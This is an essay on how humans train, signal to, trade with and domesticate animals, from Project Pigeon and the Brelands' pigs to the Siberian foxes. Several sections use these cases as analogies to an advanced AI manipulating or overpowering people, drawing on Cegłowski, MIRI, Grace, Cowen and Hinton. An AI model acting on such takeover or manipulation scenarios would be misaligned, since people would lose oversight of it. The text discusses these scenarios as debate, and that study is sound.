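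The US Navy has trained bottlenose dolphins and California sea lions since around 1960. The dolphins use their natural sonar to find mines, including buried ones, and the sea lions attach recovery lines to equipment lost on the seabed. In 1970 sea lions helped recover a rocket from a depth of about 55 metres, and in 2003 dolphins helped clear mines from the approaches to the Iraqi port of Umm Qasr. The animals work untethered in the open sea and nearly always return. The Navy has published little about their accuracy or how many fail training, so its decisions are better evidence of how useful they are. It planned to start replacing mine-hunting dolphins with robots in 2017, but still had dolphins years later.

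### The pigeon-guided bomb

Project Pigeon was probably the most ambitious attempt to direct an animal's behaviour precisely. The psychologist B. F. Skinner describes it with some bitterness in *Pigeons in a Pelican*. During the Second World War he tried to use pigeons to steer a gliding bomb called the Pelican. A lens in the bomb's nose projected an image of the ground onto a screen. A pigeon in a jacket, with only its head and neck free, pecked the target on the screen for occasional grain. If the pecks landed off-centre, air valves around the screen sent a correction to the steering.

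The pigeons ignored pistol shots, vibration and changes in pressure. One held the device on a street intersection in an aerial photograph for five minutes, although a pause of a second or two would have lost the target. Individual birds sometimes lapsed, so the engineers fitted three and used the majority's answer. If each bird is right 95% of the time and they make mistakes independently, at least two of the three are right 99.3% of the time (0.95³ + 3 × 0.95² × 0.05).

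By December 1943, less than six months after the project won a government contract, a team of three pigeons could follow a moving target around a room. The next month, the government refused to extend the contract. Skinner got one last hearing before a committee of leading scientists, where a pigeon that had been in its harness for 35 hours pecked steadily at a moving image of the target. The scientists struggled not to laugh and rejected the project.

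Skinner jokes that pigeons were easier to control than the scientists who sat on committees. He had food, a restraining jacket and months of practice with the pigeons, but only a short meeting with the scientists. The birds never guided a real bomb, so the evidence for their accuracy comes from simulations. The Navy tested the idea again after the war and found that single pigeons tracked surprisingly well but occasionally lost the target. After six years without practice, birds from the original project still pecked at the right target immediately.

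### The misbehaviour of organisms

Keller and Marian Breland worked on Project Pigeon, then went into business training animals for shows, shops and television. By 1961 they had trained more than 6,000 animals of 38 species. Their early reports were optimistic, but their 1961 paper describes animals that learned a task and later got worse at it, even though the reward stayed the same.

In one act, a pig picked up large wooden coins and carried them to a piggy bank, usually earning food after four or five. At first it ran eagerly back and forth. Over the following weeks it began to drop the coins, push them along the ground with its snout, toss them in the air and drop them again. Eventually it took about ten minutes to move four coins six feet, and it wasn't earning enough food. The Brelands suspected that the pig wasn't hungry enough, but making it hungrier made the problem worse. The same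 thing happened with pig after pig.

A raccoon learned to put one coin in a box, though it was reluctant to let go. When it had to deposit two coins, it spent minutes rubbing them together and dipping them in the box, as a raccoon might do with a crayfish. In another exhibit, where chickens were supposed to peck capsules out to customers, at least 20% of the chickens began dragging the capsules into the cage and hammering them on the floor instead.

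The Brelands called this instinctive drift. Where an animal has strong instincts related to the task, its learned behaviour gradually gives way to them, even when this delays or prevents the reward. All these animals drifted towards how their species handles food. A common later explanation is that an object that reliably leads to food starts to provoke some of the same behaviour as food.

The matching law doesn't predict this if food is the only reward, because rooting at a coin earned the pig no food. Pigs probably find rooting rewarding in itself, but the Brelands could only learn how rewarding it was by watching them. Marian Breland Bailey later recalled, in Cattle Dog Publishing's *Marian Breland Bailey Interprets Misbehavior of Organisms*, that some behaviourists, including Skinner at first, thought the couple were abandoning their field. The Brelands still used conditioning, but concluded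 that nobody could adequately predict or control a species' behaviour without knowing its instincts, evolutionary history and way of life.

Drift matters whenever the trainer hasn't chosen the other agent's motives. A trainer who uses food as a reward relies on a motive that evolved for another purpose, and the behaviour that comes with it may interfere with the task. The pigs did well for weeks or months before this happened, so early success is poor evidence of lasting control. A bigger reward may not solve the problem. The trainers had years of practice and were far more intelligent than pigs, but they missed the problem because they didn't know enough about pigs.

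Trainers can avoid some of this trouble by choosing tasks that suit the animal. Pigeons peck to eat, and Skinner's team switched to pecking for the bomb after the birds proved slow to respond to distant targets by moving their heads. The Brelands wanted a chicken to stand on a platform for 12 to 15 seconds, but more than half of their birds scratched at it. They added music and sold the result as a dancing chicken, an act based on the birds' instinct to scratch rather than on the original plan.

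The Brelands found a similar problem in another exhibit, where a chicken pulled a loop to swing a toy bat, then ran to the other end of her cage for food if the ball went far enough. When they removed the cage to take photographs, well-trained chickens jumped onto the field and chased the ball. The chickens had seemed well trained partly because the cage kept them away from the ball.

It is unclear how common drift is. The Brelands call their failures "disconcertingly frequent" but give rates only for the capsule chickens and the platform chickens. They also kept a business going with thousands of animals that mostly performed as trained. The mine-detection rats and Skinner's pigeons show that trained behaviour can stay accurate for a long time.

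### Hawking's cat and the dog with a bone

In his talk on Idle Words, Cegłowski imagines the physicist Stephen Hawking, who was almost completely paralysed, trying to get his cat into a carrier. If the cat refused, Cegłowski says, Hawking could do nothing about it, even if he had spent his career studying cats. Cegłowski compares this to a new AI on a server, which would also have no body and would have to talk people into things. He then imagines Einstein with the same cat. Einstein could use his hands, but he would have to rely on brute force, which has nothing to do with intelligence, and he might well fail.

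Barak and Edelman give a similar example in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They doubt that a superintelligent AI would be extraordinarily good at manipulating people, and say that anyone who has tried to talk a dog out of a bone knows the "diminishing returns" of being smarter. The example is a small part of their argument that AI's advantage will be greatest in short-term tasks that people can check, and much smaller in long-term strategy, because the world is too unpredictable.

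MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, replies that Einstein doesn't need force if he has time for operant conditioning (training by consequences). The evidence supports this. Pratsch and colleagues (2018) spent about six weeks training cats with food to use a carrier, and the trained cats were less stressed than untrained ones on the way to the vet. Most of the macaques learned to hold still for a needle, although this is difficult for them. An adult chimpanzee could easily overpower its trainer, but its strength made no difference when it was trained through the bars of a cage.

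So Cegłowski is wrong that Hawking could do nothing, though he is right about a cat that has to be at the vet within the hour, because conditioning takes weeks and requires a trainer who controls the food. MIRI also points out that an AI could hire someone to catch the cat. Hawking could have asked an assistant, and the example leaves out help from other people, which is one of the main ways humans get things done.

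These replies support the case for intelligence less than they seem to. Hawking could have trained his cat without being a genius. The macaques' trainers had six months to three years of experience and followed a written plan with help from more experienced colleagues. Although inventing the method took intelligence, using it mostly takes patience and good timing. None of the studies compared brilliant trainers with ordinary ones, but the returns to extra intelligence probably diminish, as Barak and Edelman suggest, once a good method exists.

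The dog with the bone is a harder case because it already has what it wants. Owners commonly teach a dog to give things up by trading, starting with dull objects and working up to bones. The matching law suggests that this will fail when the owner has nothing the dog wants more than the bone. The owner can still plan ahead by practising for months or by not giving the dog a bone at all.

A person can do much better than a second dog at getting a bone from a dog. Both can threaten, fight or wait, but the person can also trade, train the dog or shut a door. This shows that intelligence adds options, but doing better than another dog is a low standard, since the person can still get bitten.

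## Signalling and exchange without a shared language

A dog gives up a bone more readily if it expects to get something better or to get the bone back. Its owner can't tell it that either will happen, so the dog has to learn this from earlier trades. Trainers took months to teach macaques to give blood, while a nurse can usually get the same cooperation from a stranger by saying that the needle will sting for a second.

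Training relies on consequences that the animal has already experienced. Language lets people also use consequences that haven't happened yet and may never happen.

| | Between people | With an animal |
|---|---|---|
| An offer about the future | A new employee works for a month before the first payday | The animal works for a reward it has had before, and usually needs it soon |
| A condition | A farmer will pay for the ditch only if it drains the field | The animal can learn simple conditions from repeated examples, such as a whistle that means food |
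| A threat | A tenant pays the rent after a warning about eviction | The animal usually has to feel the consequence first, unless it already fears the signal |
| A promise | A bank lends money to someone who signs a contract | The animal may come to expect good treatment, but neither side can commit itself to anything specific |

When a threat between people works, nobody has to carry it out. Virtual fences come close to this with cattle, but a cow doesn't understand the warning tone until her collar has shocked her. Animals understand a few threats without training, such as a person running at them and shouting, but these convey only immediate danger. Nobody can warn a bear in spring, for example, that hunters will shoot it if it comes into town in autumn.

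Promises are harder still. A zoo can't ask an elephant to promise not to crush its keeper, so it builds a barrier instead.

### Why people don't trade with ants

Katja Grace (2023), a researcher at AI Impacts, argues in *We don't trade with ants* that ants could provide services that people want and can't get by force. They could clean the insides of pipes, chase other insects off crops, carry glue into cracks or leave a kitchen when asked. Force only lets people kill the ants and take their dirt and crumbs. Grace is responding to a common objection to the idea that an advanced AI might trade with humans instead of killing them. The objection is that humans don't trade with ants, which implies that ants have nothing people want or that people could simply take it.

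Grace estimates what ant labour would cost:

1. An ant eats about 2 milligrams a day, so a million ants eat 2 kilograms. That much sugar costs about $3, which she rounds up to $5 in case the ants need a better deal than foraging.
2. A colony of meat ants takes weeks to strip a carcass. If it takes three weeks over a 1.5-kilogram bandicoot (a small marsupial), it moves about 70 grams a day.
3. The crumbs on the floor of a small cafeteria probably weigh less than a 50-gram bread roll.
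4. So ants could clean the floor for about $5 a day, when light cleaning by people costs around $35 an hour.

These numbers don't fit together well, since a colony that eats 2 kilograms a day must be able to carry much more than 70 grams. Correcting the mistake would strengthen her conclusion, because either the ants can do more work than she assumes or a smaller colony that eats less could do the same work.

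Grace thinks people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want done or that they would give something in return. Very little communication would be enough to start. If people could offer the ants a plate of honey in the garden for leaving the house at once, both sides would gain. Such agreements would be even more valuable with larger animals. Many of the conflicts that people try to solve with guns and fences arise because animals are in the wrong place, and farmers in Kenya or Sri Lanka would probably be glad to reward elephants for staying off their fields.

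Grace qualifies her argument. Ants may lack the concepts to understand an offer, and an ant may not have enough memory or a stable enough identity to keep a commitment it made five minutes ago. She also partly accepts that being unable to communicate is just one way of being useless, which would make people's treatment of ants a fair example of how the powerful treat the useless. But she replies that even an unskilled creature can be useful if it can understand a request to move out of the way. Ants can also do things that people can't, whereas AI may eventually do everything that people can, in which case humans would have less to offer in exchange, even though they could communicate.

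One objection is that the missing ability is understanding. Ants are physically able to clean a pipe, but to do it on request they would also have to grasp the goal, divide up the work and notice when they had finished, which they probably can't do. People can already send ants some signals. Since around 1960, biologists have laid artificial scent trails that ants follow. People can use these to lead ants to a pipe, but there is no known scent they could use to ask the ants to clean it and return the next day for payment.

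A defender of Grace can reply that useful work often takes only modest understanding. Rats, for example, find landmines without knowing what a mine is. People could probably train an animal with a dog's mind and an ant colony's body to do many of the jobs on her list. But this would be closer to training than to trade, because a trained animal hasn't agreed to anything and its trainer sets the terms.

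Grace is right that human power doesn't explain why people don't trade with ants, because people would gain from trading with them if they could. Her distinction between communicating and understanding is less convincing. An agent can understand an offer about tomorrow only if it can think about tomorrow, so a better signal wouldn't be enough.

### Calling a honeyguide

The greater honeyguide is an African bird that eats beeswax. It knows where the bees' nests are, but bees can sting it to death if it tries to open one. People can drive the bees off with smoke and cut the nest out of the tree, but they have trouble finding nests. So the bird chatters at people and flies from tree to tree until they reach the nest. The people take the honey and the bird eats the leftover wax. The University of Cambridge's *How honeyguide birds talk to people* (2016) notes that this cooperation happens without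 conventional training or coercion.

Yao honey hunters in northern Mozambique call honeyguides with a loud trill followed by a grunt, which they learn from their elders. The evolutionary biologist Claire Spottiswoode and the conservationists Keith and Colleen Begg tested whether the call makes the birds more likely to guide hunters. According to Science News' *Humans, birds communicate to collaborate*, Spottiswoode walked with two Yao hunters on 72 searches of 15 minutes each. Every seven seconds a speaker played the honey-hunting call, a Yao person saying ordinary words, or the sounds of a dove. *Reciprocal signaling in honeyguide-human mutualism* reports that the call raised the chance of being guided from about 33% to 66%, and of being guided to a nest from 17% to 54%.

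To test whether the birds simply found the trill attractive, Spottiswoode and Wood, in *Culturally determined interspecies communication between humans and honeyguides* (2023), played the Yao call in Tanzania, where Hadza hunters whistle a melody to attract the birds, and the Hadza whistle in Mozambique. As a control, they used recordings of hunters calling out their own names. They made 75 searches of 30 minutes in Tanzania and 77 of 15 minutes in Mozambique. The table gives the share of searches in which a honeyguide began to guide.

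| Sound | Tanzania (Hadza area) | Mozambique (Yao area) |
|---|---|---|
| Hadza whistle | 81.5% | 25.9% |
| Yao trill and grunt | 24.0% | 73.1% |
| Hunter's own name | 26.1% | 50.0% |

The honeyguides in each place responded best to the local call, which they wouldn't do if one call were naturally more attractive to all of them. The local call also didn't carry further in its own landscape. The best explanation is that the birds learn which call identifies a useful partner, though nobody knows yet whether they learn it from each other. Guiding itself seems to be innate, because young honeyguides try it within weeks of leaving the nest. The hunters therefore use a motive the bird already has, and the bird uses the call mainly to recognise whom to guide.

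Using the right call should more than double the number of bees' nests a hunter finds. Hadza hunters find 3.3 nests an hour with a honeyguide's help and 0.5 without it. A hunter who whistles has a 0.81 chance of getting a guide, and so can expect about 0.81 × 3.3 + 0.19 × 0.5 = 2.8 nests an hour. With the Yao call the chance is 0.24, which gives about 0.24 × 3.3 + 0.76 × 0.5 = 1.2. This assumes that a bird is equally helpful once it has started guiding, whichever call attracted it.

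The hunter and the honeyguide can't negotiate, though. The hunter can't ask for a bigger nest or offer extra wax for a second one, and the bird can't object to how much wax it gets. The Yao leave wax out for the birds, sometimes on a bed of leaves. According to Science News, the Hadza bury or burn much of the wax because they believe that a hungry bird will keep guiding. The birds' high response to the Hadza whistle suggests that getting less wax hasn't discouraged them.

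Some honey-hunting peoples believe that honeyguides punish anyone who doesn't reward them by leading that person to a snake or a lion. Lloyd-Jones, Muamedi and Spottiswoode (2025), in *To Bees or Not to Bees*, recorded honeyguides in Mozambique leading people to three snakes and a dead mammal in 108 guided hunts in 2018. Spottiswoode and Lloyd-Jones saw no such cases in about 350 hunts in other years. The birds didn't lead people to these animals more often where hunters had recently failed to leave wax, but the researchers could compare only 11 hunts and couldn't tell whether the same bird was involved. The researchers think the birds probably misremembered where a bees' nest was.

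Yao hunters say they reward honeyguides partly because they expect unrewarded birds to lead them to bees' nests less often and to dangerous animals more often. If Lloyd-Jones and colleagues are right, the birds benefit from this expectation even though they make no such threat.

### Chaser's thousand words

A honeyguide call has one meaning, but an animal can learn many meanings from human speech. The best evidence of how many comes from Chaser, a border collie. *Border collie comprehends object names as verbal referents* (Pilley and Reid, 2010) reports that she learned the names of 1,022 toys, including over 800 cloth animals, at one or two names a day. A trainer showed her a toy, said its name, hid it and told her to find it, then repeated the name 20 to 40 times in each session while they played. The trainer rewarded her mostly with games and attention, which worked better than food.

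A dog can seem to know words when it is watching its trainer's face. To rule this out, the researchers put 20 toys in one room while the trainer, in another, asked the dog, Chaser, to fetch each one by name. She got at least 18 of the 20 right in each of 145 such tests. She also fetched 46 of 50 toys correctly in an auditorium with about 100 noisy students.

Chaser might have treated "sock" as meaning "fetch the sock". To test this, Pilley and Reid randomly combined three commands (to pick up a toy, touch it with a paw or touch it with her nose) with three toys. She had never heard those commands paired with those toys, but she got all 14 trials right. With nine possible responses each time, the probability of doing this by guessing is (1/9)¹⁴, or about 4 in 100 trillion.

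If the three commands work with all 1,022 names, a trainer can give Chaser 3,066 different instructions, so each instruction can carry up to log₂ 3,066, or about 11.6 bits, of information. This is a lot for an animal, but every instruction is to do something now with a nearby object. The tests included no words for "if", "unless" or "tomorrow", so they give no evidence that she could have understood an offer or a threat about the future.

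Chaser's training also took four to five hours a day for three years, or roughly 4,400 to 5,500 hours. That is about five hours per name she learned, though some of the time went on obedience, herding and other skills. The researchers stopped because they could no longer spare the time, and they saw no sign that her learning had slowed.

Few dogs could match her. In *Word learning dogs (Canis familiaris) provide an animal model*, all seven dogs that could learn object names were border collies, but 18 other border collies in the study showed no evidence of learning any. In *Dogs with a vocabulary of object labels retain them*, Dror, Miklósi and Fugazza (2024) tested five gifted dogs two years after they had learned 12 names. Without practice in between, the dogs remembered between three and nine. An owner has far fewer words for explaining something to an ordinary dog.

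### Monkeys that take hostages

Animals can also get people to do things. At the Uluwatu Temple in Bali, long-tailed macaques snatch glasses, phones and sandals from visitors and keep them until temple staff offer food. Leca, Gunst and colleagues filmed thousands of these robberies over 273 days (*Acquisition of object-robbing and object/food-bartering behaviours*, 2021). The monkeys have probably been doing this for at least 30 years. No one has seen this behaviour in other Balinese macaques that live near people.

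People care much more about some objects than others. The staff tried to bargain for 98.7% of stolen electronics and wallets and 90.6% of glasses, but only 8.4% of empty containers. Leca and colleagues also offered each of 15 monkeys a choice between an object that the staff always want back, such as a phone, and one they want less, such as a hat.

| | Juveniles | Subadults | Adults |
|---|---|---|---|
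| Attempted robberies that succeeded | 39.1% | 61.5% | 68.8% |
| Attempted exchanges that succeeded | 72.4% | 89.4% | 92.0% |
| Choices of the more valuable object in the test | 56% | 85% | 88% |

Older monkeys are stronger, which helps them pull a sandal off someone's foot. Strength doesn't explain their choices in the test, so they had probably learned which objects bring the best rewards. They also got more food for more valuable objects, and adults holding a more valuable object were more likely to refuse the food they liked least.

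People's behaviour may explain some of this. The staff may offer more food for a phone than for a hat, so a monkey that simply waits will get more for the phone. Contrary to the researchers' prediction, monkeys holding something valuable didn't turn down more offers before switching to a different food. The monkeys need only have learned that people bring better food for some objects than for others, and don't have to know what a phone is for.

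The monkeys can make this trade without language because holding the object shows what they have to offer. People could stop it by always refusing to trade, or by removing the monkeys, but each visitor wants their own phone back that day. The staff are much better than the monkeys at planning and can discuss the problem with one another, but each trade they make to recover a phone trains the monkeys to steal again.

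### Cats, dogs and babies

Pet cats can ask for food by purring. In *The cry embedded within the purr* (2009), McComb, Taylor and colleagues compared the purrs of cats that wanted food with their other purrs and found an extra high-pitched sound in the food-seeking ones. National Geographic's *Cats manipulate their owners with a cry embedded in a purr* puts this sound at about 380 hertz, close to the pitch of a crying baby. Fifty people listened to recordings of ten cats at equal volume and judged the food-seeking purrs more urgent and less pleasant, even if they had never owned a cat. The purrs seemed less urgent when the researchers removed the high-pitched sound.

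McComb and colleagues suggest that the cats exploit a sensitivity that helps people care for their own children. This is plausible, but the experiment measured how people judged the sounds, not whether they fed the cats. The cats could also learn to do this without planning it, since being fed after an annoying purr would reinforce the purr.

In *The canine model of AGI* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen uses pets to question fears about AI. He names babies and dogs as the obvious examples of creatures that manipulate humans. People gladly give dogs food, toys and advanced surgery. Friendly dogs left more puppies because people liked them, so dogs gained this care without outwitting anyone. Cowen suggests that chatbots could spread in the same way, as people recommend the ones that please them, and asks why people debating AI assume that humans and AI have nothing to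 gain from trade.

The main weakness of the example, as Cowen acknowledges, is that people spay dogs, put down many of the nasty ones and decide which dogs breed. A dog that whines for its dinner has some control over its owner, but it can't stop the owner from neutering it or giving it away. Dogs as a species have benefited greatly from people, though no dog chose that outcome.

Cowen also says that dogs are at least ten times smarter than people at getting humans to love them. This stretches the word "smart" to cover any trait that works. Dogs are good at being loved because of their history with people, and they have no general advantage over people in learning or planning. Cowen compares AI to the dog, so the comparison is reassuring only while people still decide which AIs spread.

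Geoffrey Hinton compares humans facing a more intelligent AI to a baby that controls its mother, and he proposed giving AI something like a mother's instincts. Dogs and cats are partial counterexamples to his claim that there is no other model of a less intelligent agent controlling a more intelligent one, but a baby's influence is much stronger. It can get an exhausted adult out of bed several times a night, for months, though it can't offer anything in return or threaten anyone.

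Even so, a baby controls very little. It can get milk and comfort, but it can't refuse a vaccination or choose where the family lives. Its cry conveys that something is wrong, and the parent has to work out what. A mother who does what is good for her baby, whatever it wants at the time, is looking after it more than obeying it. Humans with this kind of control over an AI might be safe and well cared for but make few of the important decisions.

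The baby's influence also depends on its parents' desire to care for it, which the baby did nothing to create and can't repair. Most parents feel this desire strongly, but some neglect or abandon their children, and crying is a common trigger for the shaking that injures or kills some babies. When a parent fails, other people can step in to protect the baby.

A motive to care for others can also benefit the wrong recipient. The honeyguide, which cooperates with people, lays its eggs in other birds' nests. According to the University of Cambridge, the chick kills its foster siblings with sharp hooks on its beak when it is a few days old. The foster parents continue to feed it.

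## Breeding animals with different motives

Rewards, shocks and fences work on motives an animal already has. A trained hawk, for example, comes back for meat and may not come back when it isn't hungry. Somebody therefore has to keep supplying the meat or mending the fence. Breeding can change the motives themselves. If people let only the friendliest animals have young, the population may come to want human company for its own sake.

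Domestication is genetic change over generations that fits a population to life with humans, whereas taming changes only the individual. The elephants in Myanmar's logging camps are tame, but each new calf is about as wild as one born in the forest. Mahouts therefore have to use ropes to tame each calf, which is unnecessary with a lamb from a domestic flock.

### The breeder's equation

A short formula predicts how quickly selection will change a trait:

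R = h²S

S, the selection differential, is the gap between the average of the animals chosen as parents and the average of their whole generation. R, the response, is how much the average changes from that generation to the next. The heritability, h², is the share of the variation in the trait that parents pass on genetically, between 0 and 1. (The symbol is h² for historical reasons, and nobody has to square anything.)

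Suppose a breeder scores foxes for tameness, and the scores form a bell curve with an average of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, so about two-thirds of the foxes score between 40 and 60. The breeder breeds only the tamest 5% of males and 20% of females. Those males average 70.6 and those females 64.0, so the parents average 67.3, which is 17.3 points above the overall average (S = 17.3). *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) reports that genes determine about 35% of the variation in farmed foxes' defensive reactions to people. With that figure as the heritability, R = 0.35 × 17.3, or about 6.1 points per generation.

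| Generation | Average score | Average of the chosen parents |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50.0 | 67.3 |
| 1 | 56.1 | 73.4 |
| 2 | 62.1 | 79.4 |
| 3 | 68.2 | 85.5 |

By the third generation, the average fox is tamer than the first parents the breeder chose. If this continued for ten generations, the average would pass 110, far above any fox in the original population.

By the same equation, breeding can't change a trait if h² is zero, because the chosen parents' advantage isn't genetic. Fur farmers tried for decades to breed foxes that would have young more than once a year, but no farmer succeeded. Trut attributes this to foxes having little or no genetic variation in when they breed.

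### The Siberian foxes

Trut's figures come from the most famous experiment on domestication. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began to breed silver foxes, a dark form of the red fox that farmers keep for fur. He started with 30 males and 100 females and selected only for tameness. Lyudmila Trut ran the work with him and continued it after he died in 1985. Each generation went through the same procedure:

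1. When a pup is a month old, an experimenter offers it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The test is repeated every month until the pup is six or seven months old.
2. At seven or eight months, the team sorts the foxes into classes. The lowest class flee or bite, the middle class put up with petting, and the top class wag their tails and whine at people.
3. The team breeds from the tamest. In later years this meant at most 5% of the males and about 20% of the females.
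4. Nobody trains the foxes, and they have only brief contact with people, so that any change in the population comes from genes.

By the sixth generation, some pups were so friendly that the team had to add an "elite" class. These foxes whimpered for attention and licked the experimenters like dogs. They made up 2% of that generation, according to Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations*, and 10% of the next, according to Undark. Trut reports the later figures. The middle column below shows the result if the average had kept rising by the 6.1 points in the example.

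| Generation | Elite foxes predicted | Elite foxes reported |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% (starting point) | 2% |
| 7 | 7% | 10% |
| 10 | 64% | 18% |
| 20 | Over 99% | 35% |
| 30 to 35 | Over 99% | 70–80% |

The prediction is accurate for one generation but much too optimistic after that. Selection tends to use up the genetic variation it depends on, so h² falls. The team also brought in foxes from commercial farms to avoid inbreeding, and these would have diluted the tameness. The 35% figure describes defensive reactions, but an elite fox must be eager for contact as well as unafraid. Even so, most of the population became elite within 40 years.

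Part of the change was a loss of fear. Ordinary fox pups begin to show fear at six weeks, but the selected pups didn't until nine weeks or later, which gave them longer to get used to people. After 12 generations their resting levels of stress hormones were slightly more than half those of a control group. The foxes also gained a motive to seek people's attention, and pups in a group snarled at each other as they competed for it. Several adults escaped from the farm for days, and all came back, though Trut thinks they probably couldn't have survived in the wild.

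This kind of breeding gives trainers an extra reward to offer, but it doesn't make an animal do anything in particular. A fox that loves people still has to learn to sit. The border collie Chaser, who learned over a thousand names, worked mostly for games and attention, which would matter little to a wild wolf.

### Were the foxes wild to begin with?

Trut wrote that the foxes Belyaev started with were already tamer than wild foxes, because people had been farming foxes since the start of the twentieth century. Popular accounts often say that he turned wild animals into pets in ten generations. *The silver fox domestication experiment* (Dugatkin, 2018) later described the founders as "what amounted to a population of wild foxes".

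*The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traced the founders further back, to fur farms on Prince Edward Island in Canada. Fur traders had repeatedly failed to breed foxes in captivity. In the 1880s, two islanders, Charles Dalton and Robert Oulton, succeeded by giving theirs large enclosures with hollow logs for dens. The island's foxes became unusually friendly, and a photograph from 1922 shows a breeder holding one in his arms. Russia's fur farms bought 65 pairs from the island in 1928. Geneticists examined the maternal DNA of 24 of the experiment's foxes, and all 24 had Canadian ancestry.

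Belyaev therefore selected for friendliness that some of his foxes' ancestors had already shown, which makes the speed of the change less surprising. In an experiment that Lord and colleagues cite, breeders who started with nervous dogs changed the dogs' behaviour within three generations. When Belyaev's institute tried the same approach with wild river otters, few bred in captivity and the project ended.

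Lord and colleagues also object to the claim that floppy ears, white patches and similar traits appeared because of selection for tameness. The Canadian foxes already had many of these traits, and nobody has shown that the tamest individual foxes are the most likely to have them. This objection doesn't affect the behavioural result. Lord and colleagues call the experiment a powerful study of behavioural genetics and accept that the selected foxes differ genetically in how they develop socially. So the experiment is good evidence that people can quickly change the motives of animals that already live and breed on farms, but weak evidence about how hard it is to get wild animals to that point.

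Breeding for tameness also leaves many motives unchanged. According to *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla*, a 2025 scientific opinion, domestication mostly changes how easily a behaviour is triggered and rarely removes it. Researchers who bred red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, for reduced fear of people got calmer birds that were just as keen to perch and bathe in dust. The Brelands' pigs ruined their piggy-bank act by rooting at the coins. People had bred pigs for thousands of years but had never needed to breed out rooting.

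### Diamond's fourteen animals

People have domesticated few of the large mammals that might have been useful to them, even though breeding can make a fox friendly in a few decades. In *Guns, Germs, and Steel* (1997), the geographer Jared Diamond counted 148 species of large land mammal, mainly plant-eaters weighing over 45 kilograms, as candidates for domestication. People domesticated 14 of them, the last around 2500 BC. Thirteen came from Europe, Asia and North Africa, and one, the ancestor of the llama, came from the Americas. None of the 51 candidates in sub-Saharan Africa was domesticated.

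Diamond proposed six barriers, any one of which is enough to rule a species out:

- Diet. A 1,000-pound cow takes about 10,000 pounds of fodder to raise. A carnivore of the same weight would take 10,000 pounds of meat, and so 100,000 pounds of fodder.
- Slow growth. People don't want to wait many years for an animal to become useful.
- Trouble breeding in captivity. Indian rulers kept cheetahs for hunting but almost never got cubs from them.
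- A nasty disposition, as in grizzly bears.
- A tendency to panic. Gazelles may batter themselves to death against a fence.
- The wrong social structure. Animals that live in herds with a clear hierarchy may accept a person as leader, but solitary or territorial ones are harder to keep together.

The elephant is Diamond's example of slow growth. Foxes can breed at a year old, while a female elephant usually has her first calf in her teens. If an elephant generation lasts 20 years, the ten generations that produced 18% elite foxes would take two centuries. The breeders would also have to feed hundreds of elephants to choose the tamest 5% of males. People found it cheaper to catch wild elephants and tame them, and many calves in logging camps have wild fathers, which would undo any selection. Domestication can therefore be too expensive even for people who have known how to handle the animal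 for thousands of years.

Zebras have never been domesticated, although they are close relatives of horses and donkeys. Dutch and German settlers in Africa tried to use them, and in the 1890s the zoologist Walter Rothschild drove a zebra-drawn carriage through London. Diamond blames the failure on zebras' "incurably vicious disposition", since they bite people and don't let go.

Steklis, Peñaherrera-Aguirre and colleagues (2024) tested explanations of this kind in *Why Were Zebras Not Domesticated?*, using data on 65 species of hoofed mammal. Body size, range of diet and living in groups didn't predict which species people had domesticated. Plains zebras have much the same social system as horses, with one stallion and several mares. The only significant predictor was capture myopathy, severe muscle damage that some animals suffer when people chase or handle them. Zebras, unlike horses, are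 prone to it. Steklis and colleagues suggest that zebras retained this extreme response because lions and hyenas kept hunting them, while horses in Eurasia faced fewer predators.

This supports something close to Diamond's panic barrier, but the whole model explains only 21% of the variation. Thousands of years of breeding may also have made horses and cattle less liable to panic, in which case their calmness is partly a result of domestication. Steklis and colleagues also didn't test growth rate, captive breeding or aggression.

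A more basic objection is that Diamond drew up his list knowing which animals had failed. With six possible barriers, it is easy to find a fault in any wild species and to overlook the same fault in a domestic one. The aurochs, the wild ancestor of cattle, was huge and dangerous. Cats are mostly solitary, and foxes pair off in territories. People can also overcome the barriers as they learn more. For example, foxes refused to breed until Dalton and Oulton put logs in their pen.

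People may also have had too little reason to keep trying. Settlers who wanted a riding animal already had horses, and nobody seems to have selected zebras for tameness over dozens of generations, which would take more than a century. We therefore can't tell from the record whether zebras are impossible to domesticate, only that a large cognitive advantage wasn't enough to make domesticating them worthwhile.

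### Three routes into domestication

The archaeologist Melinda Zeder argues that domestication usually began without a deliberate plan like the one in the fox experiment. She describes three routes to domestication, and Steklis and colleagues list the species that took each one.

| Route | How it began | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Commensal | Animals came to human settlements for food | Dogs, cats, chickens, guinea pigs |
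| Prey | Hunters began to manage herds that were running short | Sheep, goats, cattle, reindeer |
| Directed | People set out to domesticate an animal for a purpose | Horses, donkeys, camels, mink |

On the commensal route, nobody has to choose which animals breed. Suppose wolves gather around a camp to eat scraps. The most nervous ones run when a person appears and miss the food, while calmer ones stay, eat more and raise more pups. The breeder's equation applies as it does on a fox farm, except that S comes from differences in how well the wolves feed. People have an animal worth keeping only after many generations, once the wolves near the camp have become calmer. Tyler Cowen's comparison between chatbots and dogs relies on a similar process.

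According to *A universally applicable definition for domestication* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2025), red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, moved in when people began to grow rice in dry fields. Chickens took more than 500 years to become part of the human diet, so the farmers who attracted the birds are very unlikely to have planned to raise them for food.

The prey route took some planning, but the hunters' aim was a steady supply of meat rather than tame animals. They could spare the breeding females and kill young males. Later they kept herds captive and controlled which animals mated. *The story of animal domestication retold*, from Washington University in St. Louis, describes a review of large herbivores that suggests deliberate breeding mattered less than researchers had thought.

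The directed route to domestication was the last to appear, and it requires people to intend domestication from the start. Zeder points out that people who had already domesticated other animals could work around traits that would have stopped their ancestors. Belyaev is an extreme example of this route, because he knew genetics and had decided in advance what he wanted to change.

### Ants that domesticated a fungus

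Leafcutter ants carry pieces of leaf into their nests, feed them to a fungus, and eat the fungus. *Reciprocal genomic evolution in the ant–fungus agricultural symbiosis* estimates that their ancestors began farming 55 to 60 million years ago. In the simplest kind of ant farming, the fungus can also live outside the nest. *The evolution of abdominal microbiomes in fungus‐growing ants* puts the permanent domestication of one fungus at 25 to 30 million years ago and the first leafcutters at 15 to 20 million. The domesticated fungus lives only in ant colonies and grows nutritious swellings that workers pick off and feed to the larvae.

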